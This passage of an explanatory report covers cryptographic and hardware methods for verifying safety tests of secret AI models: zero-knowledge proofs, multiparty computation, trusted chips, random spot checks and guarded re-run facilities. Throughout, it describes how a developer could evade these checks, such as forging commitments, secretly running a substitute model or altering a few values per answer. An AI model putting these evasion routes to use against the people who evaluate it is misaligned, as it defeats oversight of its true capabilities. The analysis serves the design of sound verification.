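That instruction jumps to another place in the program. It adds two numbers to get an address and then sets the last binary digit to 0, so a sum of 4,001 should become 4,000. SP1's circuit left out the last step and rejected 4,001 because it isn't a multiple of 4. As a result, an honest prover could not prove a legitimate program containing such a jump.

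The theorem about this instruction was still true because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, which excluded the faulty case. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small, since ordinary software almost never produces such addresses and this failure of completeness did not let a cheat prove a false result. A hidden assumption in a soundness theorem could do more harm. Besides the theorems' assumptions, Gunton lists other things a user still has to trust, including the specification, the tools that translate the code into Lean, and Lean's own proof checker.

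Lean's checker had bugs as well. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in it and refers to two investigations of such flaws in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision, along with a proof that its checking method is consistent. Another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's tools is unlikely to affect both. Rival states could also each write their own checker, and then neither would need to trust Anthropic or Lean's developers about whether FlashProve's theorems hold.

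Independent checkers don't help if they check the wrong theorem. According to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean code is an important signal, but if an AI wrote it, readers need to run some tests first.

Proving that running code correctly implements a protocol is getting easier. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove the security of the messaging app Signal's main code library. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code that the processor runs. They contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which a computer can check, and rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes similar work on the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Solberg, FlashProve's C++ verifier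 has only been tested so far, but these projects suggest that someone could prove it correct too.

### Elliptic curves and hash functions

Even perfect code is secure only while certain mathematical problems stay hard to solve. For current AI proof systems, these problems mainly involve elliptic curves or hash functions. zkLLM, NanoZK, ZK-DeepSeek and the ezkl software that South and colleagues used rely on elliptic curves. FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2b, and Sable relies on BLAKE3.

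A large quantum computer could solve the problem behind elliptic curves. The effect on a commitment is easiest to see with small numbers. Many elliptic-curve commitments work roughly like this:

> C = w + k·r

Here w is the weight, r is a random number that the host picks, and k is a fixed number that the curve hides from everyone. Suppose k is 3. A weight of 7 with an r of 11 gives 7 + 3 × 11 = 40, but a weight of 10 with an r of 10 also gives 10 + 3 × 10 = 40. A host that used a quantum computer to find k could commit to a weight of 7 and later claim it was 10. Knowing k would let the host forge a proof of any score.

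An inspector who found k would learn much less. Modulo 101, every possible weight has some r that gives 40, so the commitment fits all of them equally well. The weight stays hidden however much computing power the inspector has, as long as the rest of the proof hides its values equally well.

Hash functions resist forgery better. Razzaq reports that Anthropic describes FlashProve as secure against quantum computers for this reason. The best known general quantum attack on a hash is a faster search that needs roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts. Finding an input that matches a 256-bit hash would take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

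The same square-root reduction matters more for Sable, which has a smaller security margin. Its error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ means a forger would need around 2¹⁰³ attempts on an ordinary computer, but an ideal quantum search might need only around 2⁵². A version meant to last for decades would therefore need stricter settings.

### Proofs that a rival can keep

A forged proof has to fool the inspector during the inspection, because the prover can't later change the dated copy in the inspector's files. But the inspector can spend as long as it likes trying to extract secrets from a genuine proof. FlashProve's proofs for a 1,000-question test take up 19 GB, which a state could store indefinitely for almost nothing while it waits for better computers or a new attack.

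The warhead measurements with bubble detectors don't have this problem. When the items match, the picture is flat, and more computing power can't recover information that the picture never contained. The closest digital equivalent is a proof with statistical zero-knowledge, which leaks almost nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. If secrecy depends on a hash function or a cipher instead, it lasts only as long as nobody breaks the function or cipher.

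Some elliptic-curve systems may therefore be better at keeping secrets in the long run than at preventing forgery. A state could reasonably prefer a system with statistical secrecy that relies on hard mathematical problems only for soundness, because soundness mainly has to hold until the inspector accepts the result.

How long the secrets need to last depends on the model. A warhead design can stay sensitive for decades, while a model's commercial value probably fades within a few years as better models replace it. But if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, its weights could remain dangerous long after they lose their commercial value.

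Multiparty computation needs the same care. A single random share reveals nothing, however powerful the computer used to analyse it, but many protocols also use encryption, for instance to deliver the dealer's random numbers. A developer who recorded the whole exchange and broke that encryption ten years later could work out the institute's questions, just as if the dealer had leaked them.

### Flaws that AI models find

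Quantum computers and AI models both threaten these systems. AI models can find flaws that experts have missed, as one did in Orchard's circuit. That flaw was a missing constraint and didn't break the underlying elliptic curves.

It does weaken a common argument that a cryptographic system can be trusted because experts have studied it for years without finding a flaw. Experts have studied elliptic curves and the leading hash functions for far longer than Orchard's circuit, but newer proof systems also depend on complicated arguments that few people have checked.

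A state with access to stronger AI models could also find a weakness in a proof system first and keep it secret. Its rival couldn't tell whether this had happened, and might hesitate to accept a proof system that the state had proposed.

An agreement could prepare for this by allowing either side to demand a change of hash function or proof system. The host would then make a new commitment and prove that it contains the same weights as the old one. It would have to do so while both sides still trusted the old commitment, because once somebody can forge openings of that commitment, it no longer shows which model took the test.

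## When would trusted hardware or spot checks do instead?

With zero-knowledge proofs and MPC, two parties don't have to trust each other's machines, but both methods need a lot of extra computation. Other methods need less, but the parties must agree to trust a chip maker, guard a room together or accept some risk of cheating. The table compares the methods on the same task, scoring a hidden model on an agreed test.

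| Method | Extra computation | Hides weights from evaluator | Hides questions from developer | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 70 to 95 times | Yes | No | Mathematics and the verifier's own software |
| MPC (Llama 2 7B) | About 230 times | Yes | Yes | Parties who follow the protocol |
| Trusted chip | As little as 1% | Yes | Yes | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine |
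| Opening random parts of the computation | Milliseconds per answer | No | No | A statistical assumption about models |
| Re-running answers in a guarded facility | A few extra runs per checked answer | Yes | No | Guards, and each side's own computer |

### How a trusted chip runs a test

Besides hiding the data it processes, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a statement of which program ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a complete test procedure around one:

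1. The TEE starts a program that both sides have inspected. It generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a private key, which never leaves the TEE and is needed to read that data.
2. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the program. This statement is an attestation, and anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's published key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
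4. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test and outputs a single score.
5. The chip signs the score together with hashes of the weights, questions and scoring program, and the TEE publishes the result in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, a TEE checks that the weights match the log and signs each reply.

The signature does the job of a zero-knowledge proof, and the developer never sees the questions.

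The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarising news and ToxicChat for harmful replies.

| | Processor with TEE | Processor without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
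| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the gap with the GPU comes from using an ordinary processor. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure excludes the TEE. With the TEE, the prices in the table put it at about 48 times.

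Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times on GPUs with built-in TEEs. Rajore and colleagues had already measured an overhead of about 1% for Llama 2 7B on H100s. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites figures of 1.05 to 2.13 times for two older image networks.

The processor versions scored lower on MMLU partly because they used 4-bit weights to save memory. A TEE can sign a statement that it made the smaller model from the original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. Memory is also a problem for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current TEEs are typically not practical for running them.

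### Who has to be trusted

AI companies are also developing protected servers for everyday use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called an early sketch. A security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. Google described a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It checks each server's attestation against Google's internal records, so an outside evaluator would still have to trust those records.

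With any TEE, the parties must trust the company that designs the chip and manages its signing keys. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, that company is Amazon, which also runs the machines. Attackers with physical access to a machine have weakened TEE guarantees, and chip makers such as NVIDIA do not promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks. These attacks matter for a safety test because the developer often owns the machine and would benefit from a false score or an early look at the questions.

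The parties could run the test on chips from several makers, so that someone who trusted any one maker could accept the score. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because a single broken TEE could leak both the weights and the questions.

### Opening random parts of the computation

A spot check needs no special chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes one in which the developer runs the model normally and proves only a tiny part of the work:

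1. The developer commits to the weights in advance.
2. For each question, it records the model's intermediate values, commits to the record and sends the answer.
3. The evaluator picks one output value at random. The developer opens that value, along with all the values and weights used to calculate it, and the evaluator repeats the calculation.
4. The evaluator picks one of those earlier values at random and does the same again, layer by layer, until it reaches the question.

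The check follows a path all the way back because a substitute model's early layers may look almost normal. A single random check would often test one of those layers and miss the difference.

The method assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in many of their intermediate values, a property the paper calls trace separation. Under this assumption, if a developer secretly runs a cheaper model, the recorded values won't fit the committed weights, and checking a random path will probably expose the mismatch.

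For Llama 2 7B, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a full proof on the same machine. The evaluator's check took about 12 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB.

The researchers tested the assumption on two pairs of models. One pair was two versions of ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights. One version told dogs from cats and the other told dogs from squirrels. They showed both versions 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. Although both versions were identifying dogs, their values differed by an average of at least 0.07 along every path.

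The other pair was the chat version of Llama 2 7B and its base model, whose weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the average difference grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. The method therefore has to distinguish small differences from rounding errors, especially in the early layers.

A dishonest developer could also invent a record that fits the real weights but leads to a different answer. The researchers used a computer search to look for such records and checked the results on about 3.5 million paths. The mismatch was never below 0.373. They say stronger attacks may exist, and that security against every kind of cheating remains an open problem for language models.

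### Why repeated checks and penalties matter

Changing one value in a layer of N values is the hardest kind of cheating to catch, because a random path passes through that value with a probability of only 1/N. In a layer with 4,096 values, the chance is about 0.02%. If a developer could alter all 500 answers in a safety test this way, one check per answer would miss every change about 89% of the time:

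> (1 − 1/4,096)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89

A company that did this to millions of customers' answers would almost certainly get caught. The evaluator can also check several paths per answer, although this makes the proofs larger.

Penalties can deter cheating even when each check is unlikely to catch it. If cheating saves one cent per answer and the evaluator has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it, a fine of more than about $41 makes cheating unprofitable on average. This may work for a company that wants to save money, but a state hiding a dangerous ability might not care about the fine.

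The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals roughly 800,000 weights. At that rate, 9,000 proofs would reveal as many weights as Llama 2 7B contains, though some would be repeats. The researchers suggest they could add secrecy later and the method would still be much faster than current proof systems.

Other checks that need little compute have a similar limitation. The MPC-based check from February 2026 assumes public weights. *Maverick* (2026) lets a customer check replies without adding any work for the server, but the customer needs access to the model's weights.

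### Re-running answers in a guarded facility

Rival states could instead run the model again and see whether it gives the same answer. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes doing this inside the developer's data centre:

1. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspector. The developer keeps the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for such a device.
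2. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the developer enters the matching data into a small guarded facility with no open connection to the outside.
3. Three computers re-run the model on that data. The developer trusts one of them, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. The computers compare their results. Only an agreed result can leave, and both sides see it.

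The inspector's computer handles the secret weights but can't send them out, because its output has to match the output of the developer's computer. So both sides only need to trust simple parts, such as cable splitters made of fused glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

A rigged computer could still leak one bit each time it disagrees on purpose, so the two sides would need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate. The three computers also have to reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya says they can do this if the developer records the chip type, the software, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together.

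With random sampling, an inspector needs to check only a small share of a large service's answers. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the answers were false. A test with 500 questions is small enough to re-run in full. However, the system is still a proposal, and Cankaya lists basic problems that remain unsolved, such as how to power the guarded computers securely.

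### What verification studies recommend

Studies of international agreements have mostly favoured hardware and inspectors. The 2025 RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues describes six ways to check large-scale AI computing:

- security features in AI chips, including TEEs
- devices that monitor network traffic
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
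- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

None of the six relies mainly on zero-knowledge proofs or MPC. The paper says that zkSNARKs still had "enormous compute overhead costs" in early 2025 and don't hide a model's architecture. It suggests that TEEs "may be highly applicable" but warns about untrusted chip suppliers. For the network devices and sensors, it proposes running evaluations on separate chips in small clusters that both sides can guard.

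Baker and colleagues don't consider the technical options ready either. They expect states could get around the chips, network devices and sensors until much more research is done. Methods based on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that would examine sensitive data and output only a result. The paper rates the bot's feasibility as medium and estimates that development would take one to four years. It calls this "zero-knowledge work", but the bot would provide no cryptographic proof, and secrecy would depend on the bot resisting manipulation.

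Cankaya's "plan A" is the guarded facility, and zero-knowledge proofs are "plan B", which would replace it if they mature. Cankaya finds that random checks could use few enough GPUs to be practical even with zkLLM. Using 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 to make proofs could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

### Have the results of 2026 changed the picture?

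FlashProve does the same kind of check with much less GPU time. At 9.3 seconds per request, one H100 can make about 9,300 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above about 0.03%. But each proof covers a shorter text than in Cankaya's example and normally confirms only one output token.

The RAND paper's objection about computation is out of date for short-answer tests, since the proofs for 1,000 multiple-choice questions would cost about $6.50. Its objection about architecture still applies to FlashProve. Long answers and tests with tools remain difficult to prove. Cankaya lists exact proofs of floating-point models as an open problem, which Song's sampled proofs only partly solve.

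*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many of the approaches discussed there weren't ready for large-scale use, and that meaningful assurance will probably require combining them. The 2026 results help MPC less, and it is still far too slow for long tests on large models.

### Tests that need a laboratory or an expert

Faster proofs would not be enough for some tests, such as those where an expert must judge whether a model's instructions would work or a laboratory must test a molecule the model designed. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can handle all checks of this kind.

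Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes every laboratory test. A cheat could pick a random molecule, invent perfect results and otherwise behave like an honest company. The verifier could expose the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which would require knowing what the molecule is. A method that catches the cheat would therefore also reveal an honest company's secret.

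The laboratory can solve this problem by signing its results. The company can then prove that it has signed results for its molecule without showing the molecule to the verifier. If the outside source is a database or another AI model, a TEE can provide the signatures. Chiesa and colleagues note that the signer sees the secret and that everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results.

### When states trust no common chip maker

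The case for cryptography is strongest between rival states. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust a commercial chip maker to resist foreign governments, or even its own government. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The inspector can check a zero-knowledge proof on its own computer, and no foreign device handles the weights. In a guarded facility, the inspector's computer handles the whole model, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter.

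Supporters of hardware and inspectors can reply that states will need inspectors anyway, because a proof about one model cannot reveal undeclared computers. A guarded facility can also run the model exactly as customers use it, including long answers and random sampling. These checks don't have to catch every violation, because a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, and even a modest chance of exposure may deter it if the consequences are serious.

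Trusted hardware is easier to use between a company and its regulator than between rival states. If the company and regulator trust the same chip maker and keep the machine where the developer can't tamper with it, a trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide the weights and the questions with little overhead. Rival states could reasonably use proofs for short-answer tests and a guarded facility for longer ones. But if the questions must also stay secret from the developer, the published guarded-facility design would need changes, because it re-runs requests that the developer has already seen.
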